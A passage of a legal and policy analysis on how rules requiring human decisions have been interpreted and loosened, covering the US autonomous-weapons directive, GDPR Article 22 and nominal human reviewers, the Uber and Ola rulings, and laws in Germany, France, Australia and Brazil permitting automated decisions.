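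This reading reflects how difficult approval might be in practice, since three senior officials with different responsibilities all had to agree. As late as 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but technical problems or a lack of demand could explain that as much as the directive.

"Moratorium" is a misleading description of the directive. Human Rights Watch treated the directive's list of weapons as a limit, but the list determines which weapons need senior review. That review is the normal route for any weapon not on the list, and the directive uses the term "waiver" only for its urgent-need provision. Human Rights Watch also read the directive as setting a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" when forces use lethal force, but the directive never uses that phrase.

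The ten-year figure comes from the directive's expiry date. The department had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. The senior review would have lapsed with it, so the expiry date did not commit the department to restraint until then. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) shows that the department amended the directive in May 2017. The department replaced it in January 2023, and in 2026 the president ordered another revision.

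Mark Gubrud, writing for a group that campaigned for arms control on robots, took almost the opposite view in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Gubrud described the policy as, at first glance, "a stony rejection" of the calls for a ban. In Gubrud's reading, the department presumed that it would develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons, and the directive only set out how. Gubrud quoted a line that commanders "shall" use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive.

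The full line requires commanders to use the weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. It limits how commanders use the weapons but does not order them to use them, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. But Gubrud was right that the department had not ruled these weapons out. It had created an official approval process, and a developer could now find out exactly whose agreement a lethal autonomous weapon would need.

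Human Rights Watch and Gubrud agreed that the United States was the first country to publish a policy of this kind. This supports a third reading, that the directive set rules where no specific public rule had existed. It also explains why the other two readings seem plausible, since a first rule that permits something under conditions looks like a restraint to people who expected no rule and like a licence to people who wanted a ban.

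### Whether the directive weakened an earlier rule

Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. An American service proposing a similar weapon in 2011 would have needed a legal review and the usual approvals for a new weapon, but no published rule on autonomy would have restricted it. From November 2012, the rules for such a weapon were stricter. The service would also have needed the agreement of the three senior officials, because the drone attacks with explosive force and is not a local defence.

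The argument that the 2012 directive softened US policy depends on the Defense Department's 2011 roadmap, which said that people would keep control over the choice of individual targets in unmanned systems. The directive created a procedure for officials to approve unmanned weapons that chose their own targets, and its general standard was "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. If the roadmap had been binding, the directive would have substantially softened the requirement for attacks on people.

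The roadmap was a forecast that the department could have abandoned without amending a rule, whereas the directive bound every part of the department. On the public evidence, therefore, the department did not soften a requirement for human decisions in 2012. Rules of engagement for particular operations, which the military often keeps secret, may have required a person to approve each strike, but the directive told commanders to follow the applicable rules and did not relax them.

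The department's public assurance that people would choose the targets did weaken. In its next roadmap, for 2013 to 2038, the department looked forward to "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required" for unmanned forces (quoted in Galdorisi, 2021). The directive did not prevent that reduction. It required senior officials to examine the most contentious weapons first, and let them decide how much human judgment was appropriate.

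## GDPR Article 22 and the meaning of "solely", 2016 to 2023

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. Article 22 of the regulation replaced Article 15 of the directive. Loan applicants in Britain and Germany could now rely on the same text. Previously, British law had provided a system of written notices, while German law had imposed a ban. Article 22 kept the word "solely" and, like Article 15, did not define it.

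### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right covers decisions based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Several countries have used the second exception to pass laws that permit full automation in particular fields.

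An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Software alone may make these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are compulsory in both cases.

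Recital 71, a passage in the regulation's preamble, helps courts interpret the article but creates no duties of its own. It gives two examples of decisions the article covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. It also states that safeguards should include an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not mention.

The text differs from the 1995 directive in several places:

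| Point | Directive, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing covered | Processing that evaluates personal aspects | Any automated processing, including profiling |
| Effect on the person | Legal or significant | Legal or "similarly" significant |
| Contract exception | Decisions taken in the course of a contract or an application for one | Only decisions "necessary" for the contract |
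| Consent exception | None | Explicit consent |
| Safeguards under the contract exception | "Suitable measures", such as letting the person give a view | At least human intervention, a chance to give a view and a way to contest |

The 2016 text is stricter on a bank that rejects an applicant by software alone. The bank must show that automation is necessary for the contract, and the applicant can insist that a person look at the case.

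The GDPR's consent exception, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, softens the requirement for a human decision. It allows software to make a decision that no contract requires and no law authorises, as long as the person explicitly agrees.

Courts have limited when organisations can rely on consent. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (2022) notes that explicit consent requires a more formal act than ordinary consent, such as a signed statement, and that Italy's Court of Cassation accepts it only from people who have adequate information. In 2021 a Stockholm court held that pupils could not freely consent to facial recognition at school because the school had power over them, according to *Facial Recognition — Credit Scoring*, a chapter of *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a survey of cases by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A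 bank that refused to consider anyone who withheld consent would face a similar objection.

### A ban, or a right that people must use

The word "right" in Article 22 can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a bank may refuse loans by software alone until an applicant objects. On the wide reading, even if no applicant objects, the bank may not do this unless an exception applies.

The European Banking Federation preferred the narrow reading. Its *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) asked regulators to focus on the right "instead of full prohibition". Article 22's wording and placement give this view some support. The article describes a right, is in a chapter on rights, and shares a section with the right to object, which people have to exercise themselves.

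The Article 29 Working Party chose the wide reading in guidelines it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018 after inviting comments. It described Article 22(1) as a "general prohibition" that applies whether or not the person affected takes any action. It relied mainly on recital 71, under which automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases. That wording would make little sense if organisations could also make such decisions freely in all other cases.

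The exceptions support the same conclusion. If Article 22 only let people object, the exception for explicit consent would have little purpose, because someone who has just agreed to an automated decision is unlikely to object to it.

Whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object determines whether the bank or the loan applicant has to act first. Online lenders can refuse within seconds, so an applicant with only a right to object would usually learn of the decision too late to prevent it. Under a ban, the bank must identify a valid exception before it switches the software on. The reading of Article 22 as a ban has largely prevailed. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) already described the article as prohibiting solely automated decisions in principle, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

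### What counts as a decision

Many organisations reach a result in several stages, some handled by software and others by people. A narrow reading of "decision" covers only the last stage, such as a bank telling an applicant yes or no. A wide reading also covers earlier steps that wholly or largely settle the outcome, such as calculating a score or screening out applications.

British officials relied on a narrow idea of a decision when campaigners challenged software that sorted visa applications. *When is a decision automated*, a study of automation in public administration, quotes their position that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. But a tool that only allocates applications can still affect the results, for example by sending one applicant to an officer with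 plenty of time and another to a queue for quick refusals.

Hungary's data protection authority examined a bank that used software to detect emotions in customers' voices and decide whom to call back first. The survey's *Conclusion* reports that the authority did not assess the system under Article 22 because it saw "no direct decision-making". It still fined the bank more than €650,000 for breaking other parts of the GDPR.

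Other authorities have assessed each stage of a decision separately. The lender Svea Ekonomi used software that automatically excluded applicants above a certain age from further assessment. In April 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman treated that exclusion as an automated decision under Article 22. The data protection authority in the German state of Saxony reached a similar conclusion about software that would have ranked job applicants for the state chancellery. People would have conducted the interviews, but the ranking alone would have determined who was interviewed.

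These cases show why it can be misleading to ask whether a whole system is automated. Suppose a bank's software rejects everyone below a certain score and passes the other files to a clerk, who decides whether those applicants get a loan. Applicants rejected by the software receive a solely automated decision, even though the bank can truthfully say that it employs a clerk to assess loans. Whether Article 22 applies therefore has to be settled for each applicant.

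A score from a credit agency is harder to classify, because somebody at the bank may still examine every file. The Working Party said that Article 22 does not apply when a human decides on a loan application using an automatically produced profile, but does apply when an algorithm decides and delivers the answer without any "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". The regulators thus treated the bank as the decision-maker, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice had done in 2014. The EU's Court of Justice moved away from this approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

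### "Based solely on"

Under the literal reading of "solely", which is also the narrowest, Article 22 does not apply if any person takes part, because the decision then has another basis besides the software. The wide reading applies Article 22 even when people take part, if they have no influence on the outcome. Bygrave argued for the wide reading in 2000, and Germany wrote something close to it into statute in 2009. The GDPR contains no equivalent of the German sentence, so the question was open again.

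The Working Party wrote that "solely" means "there is no human involvement in the decision process". But it warned that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight counts only if the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

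Campaigners had welcomed this approach in the draft. Privacy International (2017) specifically supported the sentence on fabricated involvement.

In the loan case, a trainee who must ask a manager before overturning a refusal lacks authority, and someone who cannot tell why the score is low may lack competence. A clerk who sees the score but not the applicant's payslips cannot consider all the relevant data. If the bank gives an experienced clerk the whole file, enough time and the power to approve the loan, the refusal is no longer solely automated, even if the clerk agrees with the software.

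The guidelines do not resolve the case of a clerk who has full authority and opens every file but has never overturned a suggested refusal. Such a clerk meets the conditions on authority and data but arguably has no "actual influence on the result". Thousands of refusals without a change are evidence of rubber-stamping but not proof, because the software might be good enough that a careful clerk would agree with it.

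Gellert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on a computer's recommendation. They wanted courts to clarify the line between fully and partly automated decisions.

### Why a bank might add a nominal reviewer

A bank gains a lot if its decisions fall outside Article 22, because it does not have to qualify for one of the three exceptions or offer a human review after a refusal. It also does not have the specific duty to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Working Party treated as compulsory for solely automated decisions but only as good practice for others.

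The Working Party itself pointed out this way of complying. It wrote that an organisation that cannot rely on an exception can still use profiling by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention", so that the process is no longer fully automated. The advice is sensible if the intervention is real, since the rule is meant to secure more human judgment. But a nominal reviewer costs much less than a real one and can look the same in the bank's records.

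Suppose the bank's software suggests 1,000 refusals a day. If a clerk takes 20 minutes to read each file and form a view, the bank needs about 42 clerks working eight-hour days. One clerk could click "confirm" on all 1,000 in under three hours, at ten seconds each. If the authorities accept both arrangements as human involvement, the bank has little financial reason to choose the first.

The GDPR's provision on impact assessments, which are written studies of the risks of a data-processing system, does not create this incentive because it has a different trigger. An organisation must carry out an assessment if it systematically evaluates people and takes significant decisions "based on" automated processing. Because the provision omits the word "solely", the Working Party concluded that it also covers partly automated decisions. The bank must therefore still carry out an assessment if it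 adds a clerk, even if doing so exempts it from the ban.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

The Working Party's examples of legal effects were cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. It described "similarly" significant effects less exactly. The directive had not included the word "similarly", so the Working Party reasoned that the effect must now be comparable to a legal one, and that Article 22 covers only serious consequences. A decision might qualify if it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

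Refusing a loan has a legal or similarly significant effect on either a narrow or a wide reading of Article 22, since recital 71 lists it. It is less clear whether approving a smaller loan or charging a higher interest rate does. On the narrow reading, the applicant got a loan and suffered no serious harm, but on the wide reading, the terms can matter as much as the approval. The Working Party accepted that personalised prices could have a significant effect if they were high enough to bar someone from a product. It also described a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people in the same area shop and repay.

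The same act can also affect people differently. In the Working Party's view, most online advertising falls below the threshold, but repeatedly showing advertisements for expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty may meet it. This makes the condition more responsive to actual harm, but a company cannot always know in advance whether Article 22 applies, because it may not know how vulnerable a particular customer is.

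According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, authorities decide such questions case by case. They look at whether the data is sensitive, how long the effects last, and whether the person loses income or the chance to earn it.

### "Necessary" for a contract

A broad reading of "necessary" weakens people's protection because it widens an exception. A bank might argue that automated refusals are necessary because they let it answer applicants quickly and cheaply. On a stricter reading, they are necessary only if the bank could not reasonably reach the decision any other way. That would be difficult to show for an ordinary loan, because banks long used clerks to assess loans.

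The Working Party stated the strict test that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means can achieve the same goal. But it accepted that routine human involvement can be "impractical or impossible due to the sheer quantity of data being processed". Its example was an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for a job, who may need software to produce a shortlist.

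That example leaves a large opening for online lenders. A lender with thousands of applications a day might rely on it, though a small bank with ten hardly could. A lender also partly chooses its volume, and it helps make automated decisions necessary if it designs a product around instant answers and hires no clerks.

The Finnish ombudsman looked instead at the data behind the decision. Age alone does not show whether someone can repay, so Svea Ekonomi could not call a refusal based on age necessary for a credit contract. The company would also have had to consider the applicant's financial position. A lender could meet this test without human involvement if its software properly assessed income and debts.

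If the exception applies, the rejected applicant has a right to have the decision reviewed afterwards. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides. The Working Party requires nearly the same of a clerk whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but under the exception the bank has to pay for a review only when an applicant asks for one.

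### The Uber and Ola cases

The most detailed rulings on human involvement came from lawsuits by taxi drivers against Uber and Ola, which run apps that match drivers with passengers. The drivers were mainly British, but they sued in Amsterdam because both businesses had companies in the Netherlands. They wanted to know how the companies used software to manage them and, in some cases, why Uber had closed their accounts. Their right to learn the logic behind these decisions depended on whether the decisions fell under Article 22.

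In one of three cases the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. Uber said that software flagged possible fraud but that an "Operational Risk team" made the decisions. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *March 2021*, two members of the team had to agree. The court concluded that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers information about the algorithm.

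The court never tested what Uber's risk team did, because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of it. Under Dutch civil procedure, as Gellert and colleagues explain, a court treats one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The court appears to have accepted that two employees are enough, but its decision depended on this rule of evidence.

The other two judgments of that month dealt mainly with the software's effects on drivers. The court held that the drivers had not shown that Uber's system for matching them with passengers affected them significantly. It reached the same conclusion about Ola's trip allocation, earning profiles and system for detecting irregularities. However, Ola also deducted money from drivers automatically when its software classed a ride as invalid, which affected their rights under the contract. The court ordered Ola to disclose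 the main criteria behind these deductions and the part each played.

In a separate case in 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court found that these dismissals could count as solely automated decisions. But the App Drivers & Couriers Union's own announcement, *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, describes the ruling as a default judgment, meaning Uber had not defended the claim. The court reached opposite conclusions about dismissals at the same company, and in each case it had heard only one side on the decisive point.

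The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine the evidence, and on 4 April 2023 it overturned the ruling on the four deactivated drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the court's reasoning. Uber claimed that members of its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or given them a hearing. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

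The court found only that Uber had failed to prove that the Krakow team did enough. In the loan case, a bank before this court would need evidence that its clerks examined files and sometimes reached a different result. A job description that gave them the power to do so would probably not be enough.

The appeal court also took a wider view of which decisions significantly affect drivers. Across the three cases, the decisions that met the legal test included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. In 2021 the lower court had held that Article 22 did not cover ride assignment.

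In the commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) calls the three appeal rulings a partial victory for the drivers. The court granted most of their requests but rejected those of one driver. It required the companies to explain which factors their software considered and how it weighted them overall, and did not let the companies withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023, Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty in the follow-up to the case, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

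But the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objected that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and that people need an explanation in those cases too. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. The GDPR allows both views, since it requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22.

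The Dutch limit strengthens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Loan applicants who suspect that a clerk merely confirmed the score need information from the bank to prove it. If the bank can refuse to provide that information because a clerk was involved, applicants may never be able to show that the clerk had no influence. The appeal ruling reduces this problem by making the company prove that its review is real, but applicants still have to go to court to benefit from it.

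In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations of drivers. The French authority, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason for the fine as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. If no person took part, these decisions were solely automated even on the literal reading of "solely", so the fine does little to settle how much a reviewer must do. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that Uber would appeal and that the company said its policies included human reviews.

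### How other courts and authorities applied the rule

Research on the old directive had found no court cases about Article 15. For its 2022 survey, the Future of Privacy Forum gathered more than 70 cases on automated decisions from 18 European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. These included 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidance documents from data protection authorities.

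These figures show that the rule was no longer dormant, but they do not measure how often people won. The survey includes general guidance and some material from before the GDPR, and many of the cases were decided on other provisions. It covers only published decisions, so it cannot show how many companies changed their practices without a dispute, or how many ignored the rule without being caught.

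In its *Conclusion*, the survey describes the threshold for applying Article 22 as high but gives several cases where courts and authorities found that a system met it. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that, when assessing human involvement, courts and authorities looked well beyond whether a person was present, examining factors such as reporting lines, the chain of approval, internal policies and staff training. Training mattered partly because employees need to know what to consider besides the software's recommendation, as in the Portuguese authority's decision on a university that used software to monitor students during online exams.

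Authorities still disagreed about credit decisions. In a case about CaixaBank, Spain's data protection authority made remarks similar to the German court's 2014 view that a score is not an automated decision if a human ultimately decides on the loan. The Finnish ombudsman found that Article 22 did apply to Svea Ekonomi's age limit. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because no human reviewed applicants above the age limit. But neither establishes how much the human must do, so they leave open whether Article 22 applies when a clerk merely confirms a refusal.

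### The case for reading the rule narrowly

Companies reasonably want to know beforehand which rules apply to them. A literal reading of "solely" is easy to apply, because a bank only has to check whether a person takes part. Under the test in the guidelines, the bank has to judge the person's competence and influence, and a regulator may later dispute that judgment. A company could hire reviewers in good faith, as Uber says it did, and learn years later that a court considers their work symbolic.

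A second concern is that a broad rule would hamper useful or harmless automation. The EBF argued that human decisions are often biased and that automated ones can be fairer and more accurate. If so, requiring a bank's clerks to review the software's decisions might make lending slower, more expensive and less fair. Some online services would also be unable to review every file manually.

These arguments apply better to other parts of Article 22 than to "solely", and accepting them does not require treating a clerk's signature as a human decision. Harmless automation is already outside the rule if it has no legal or similarly significant effect. A company that cannot review every case can rely on the contract exception if automation is necessary, and then provide human intervention only for those who ask. Possible gains in fairness are a reason to let legislatures authorise particular systems,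 which the article also allows.

The argument from legal certainty is stronger, but accepting it would make Article 22 easy to avoid. If any human step is enough, a bank can be certain that Article 22 will not apply, because it can always add a signature. The rule would then bind only organisations that admitted that nobody reviewed their decisions. Regulators can make the wider test more predictable by specifying, for example, that reviewers should see the whole file and that the bank should record how often they overturn the software.

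Even under the narrow reading, applicants would keep some protection. The rest of the GDPR requires a lawful basis, accurate data and fair processing, and the Hungarian bank's fine shows that authorities can penalise the use of automated systems without relying on Article 22. But those provisions do not require a person to take part. A bank with accurate data and a well-tested score could comply with all of them even if its clerk confirmed 1,000 refusals in a morning.

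## Laws and treaties rewritten to permit full automation, 2014 to 2022

The dispute over "solely" concerned a word that nobody had changed. In the same years, other governments and parliaments changed the text itself so that a car could drive itself or a computer could issue an official decision. Such changes leave a public record of who proposed them and, usually, why. Most came with conditions, which range from strict limits on what a machine may decide to rules that require almost nothing of a person.

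### Drivers who can take over, 2016

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 8(5) says that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". The carmakers' association OICA pointed out in 2013 that these words had raised doubts about modern driver assistance systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Lane-keeping systems, for example, steer the car even when someone is sitting at the wheel.

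In early March 2014, Pesut told a conference that the UN's road safety forum had not agreed on whether to change the treaty, and that one option was to leave Article 8 alone (*Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving*, 2014). Three weeks later the forum adopted a proposal from Germany, Austria, Belgium, France and Italy to amend Articles 8 and 39 (United Nations, *Proposition d'amendements aux articles 8 et 39 de la Convention*, 2014). Some of these countries had a commercial interest in the change. The news site IOL reported, for example, that Germany's premium carmakers depended on selling the most sophisticated features available.

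The amendment kept the old sentence and added Article 8(5bis), whose wording appears in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016) in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad. The article treats a system that influences the driving as compatible with the driver's duty of control if the system meets the international technical rules for vehicles. A system that does not meet those rules still counts as compatible if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

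For a lane-keeping system that the driver can override, the change was mostly a clarification, because a driver who can take back the steering at any moment was arguably in control all along. But it weakened the treaty's requirement for human control by no longer requiring an override for systems that meet the technical rules. Those rules may still require one, but the UN's vehicle forum can rewrite them without amending the treaty.

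The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts both forums, justified the change on the grounds that human error is the main cause of road accidents. In a press release reprinted by International Diplomat as *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, it announced that from 23 March 2016 the convention would explicitly allow technologies "transferring driving tasks to the vehicle". The amendment did not change Article 8(1), so the car still needed a driver.

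### Cars without a driver, 2022

Under Article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated system is driving (UNECE, *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2020). The system must comply with the technical rules for vehicles and with domestic law on how they operate, and it must be able to perform every real-time driving task, including watching the road and responding to events. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland submitted the draft article in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020).

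The sponsors wanted a consistent approach to a technology that might make roads safer. They wrote that the deeming provision "respects the Convention's substantive requirements". That is hard to accept for an empty taxi, because the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) defines a driver as a person and requires drivers to be physically and mentally fit to drive. An empty taxi that nobody controls remotely has no such driver, and since July 2022 the treaty has not required one.

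The British government nevertheless called the amendment "merely clarificatory". In the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), it argued that the convention had always been flexible enough for automated vehicles, and that each country could use its own law to ensure that somebody or something fulfilled the driver's duties. Britain had an interest in this reading because it was already regulating automated driving on that basis. It had also helped lead the drafting of the amendment, which would have been less urgent if every country had read the old text the same way.

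Article 34 bis leaves the human role to national law. A country can require a remote supervisor, or refuse to allow driverless cars at all, because the article applies only in countries whose own rules the vehicle meets. But the article contains no safety standard and does not require anyone to watch the vehicle. Governments could also accept it without doing anything, because under the convention's procedure an amendment counts as accepted unless a third of the parties reject it or call for a conference within 12 months.

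In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, record safety data, report on performance once the vehicles are in use, and show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. In countries that apply these rules, the manufacturer takes on much of the responsibility that the convention placed on a driver.

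### German decisions without discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure governs binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits and fee notices. It had long contained rules for decisions officials made with the help of automatic equipment, but none for decisions made without an official. Section 35a added rules for decisions without an official on 1 January 2017, according to *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, a study of fully automated decisions.

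The section, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment). An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to order the removal of an illegal building. It has a margin of assessment if it makes the final judgment on an open-ended criterion, as an examiner does when marking an essay. If it has neither, only one decision is lawful once it has established the facts.

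Section 35a became law as part of a reform of tax procedure. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2016), gave digitalisation, global economic ties and an ageing, shrinking population as the reasons tax administration had to change.

Section 35a does not by itself authorise the automation of any particular decision; another provision must permit it. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* is one such provision. It lets public broadcasters issue notices about the broadcasting fee fully automatically, and repeats section 35a's condition about discretion. A household that owes a fixed fee loses little if no official looks at the notice.

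Even when the law leaves no discretion, a decision can depend on disputed facts, such as whether someone lives at an address. The reform therefore also required authorities to consider important facts that the automatic process would miss, if the person concerned supplied them. A later bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied both provisions.

Section 35a may not have weakened the requirement for human decisions. The general act had not expressly required an official to make every decision, and the new section allowed full automation only where an official would have had no choice to make.

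### France's exemption for public authorities

From 1978, France barred public authorities from basing certain decisions on an automated profile alone. In 2018, the government's bill to adapt the law to the GDPR widened this ban but exempted individual administrative decisions from it, using the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises.

The Senate tried to amend the article so that a decision would be void if the authority failed to disclose that it had used an algorithm (Sénat, *Aperçu de l'amendement*, 2022). The final law included that penalty for fully automated decisions. An amendment in the lower house required authorities to be able to give the person concerned a detailed and intelligible explanation of how the algorithm had handled their case (Assemblée nationale records). Its sponsors wanted to stop authorities from using algorithms they could no longer control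 or explain, such as deep learning.

A group of senators then challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which upheld the exemption in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The Council relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main characteristics. If secrecy rules prevent this, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.
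- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone, and can also go to court.
- The authority must keep control of the algorithm and of any changes to it.

The Council concluded from the duty of control that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's supervision and approval. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained a model, approved it and then froze it, but it would have to explain each result in detail, which is difficult with the deep learning systems that the amendment's sponsors had in mind.

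The 1978 law prohibited a benefits office, for example, from refusing someone support on the basis of an automated profile with no official involved. Since 2018, the office has been able to do this if it meets the conditions, and a person considers the case only if the applicant appeals. However, the reform made the data protection law stricter for decisions based on a calculation without a profile, because the old ban did not cover them.

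French law also gives authorities less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because having an official sign the result does not exempt them from disclosure duties. According to Vie publique, a government information service, these duties date from 2016 and apply whenever an authority uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision.

### Australian deeming provisions and the Pintarich case

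Australian statutes usually give decisions to a named office-holder. Several also let the office-holder arrange for a computer program to decide, and they treat the program's decision as the office-holder's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act does this for the immigration minister, and section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act does it for the head of the responsible department. Both provisions date from the early 2000s, well before the European changes.

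These provisions keep the official's formal role but no longer require anyone to consider the case. As safeguards, the minister must keep control of the computer program that makes migration decisions, and can replace a decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program malfunctioned. People can also challenge automated decisions in the ordinary ways, because the law attributes them to an official.

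The Pintarich case shows what can happen without such a provision. Mr Pintarich owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, according to Accountants Daily, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer used a computer template to send him a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including the estimated interest. This sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax. The officer could not change the template's text or interest calculation.

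In May 2016 the tax office made a different decision about the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the rest in its letter and could not decide again. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the first judge rejected this because nothing showed that an authorised officer had deliberated on the request.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia agreed by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that here there had been only the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with authorities' growing use of automated systems. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter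 generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

The majority's test is, on its face, a strict requirement for a human decision, but here it meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter and the taxpayer had nothing to enforce. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) complained that asking whether a decision had been made was of practically no help in running a modern tax system. A deeming provision covering the letter might have helped Pintarich by making the computer's output binding on the office. But the same provision would also make an unfavourable output binding on the citizen, even if no official had considered the case.

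### Brazil's right to review by a person

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (Presidência da República, 2018), originally gave people the right to have a natural person, meaning a human being, review decisions made solely by automated processing. The law did not ban such decisions, so this right was its only requirement for human involvement in them. If software refused a loan application, for example, the applicant could insist that a person review it.

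In December 2018, four months after the right was created, President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, a decree with the immediate force of law. It kept the right to a review but dropped the words "by a natural person". When Congress considered whether to convert the measure into permanent law, it restored the requirement in a new paragraph. LegisCompliance (2019) reproduces the wording, under which the review "deverá ser realizada por pessoa natural" (must be carried out by a natural person). The new data protection authority was to set the details, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data processing.

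President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019, on the advice of the economy and science ministries, the comptroller general's office and the central bank. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the main objection was that mandatory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable. In his veto message, Bolsonaro also predicted that it would harm credit analysis and the supply of loans.

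This objection was somewhat persuasive against a duty to review every contested decision by hand. It was weaker against the paragraph Congress had passed, which would have let the authority set lighter duties for start-ups or for companies handling large volumes of data. The consumer institute Idec asked Congress to override the veto, but deputies and senators upheld it on 2 October 2019. Serpro (2019), the state's IT company, explained that a machine may therefore carry out the review.

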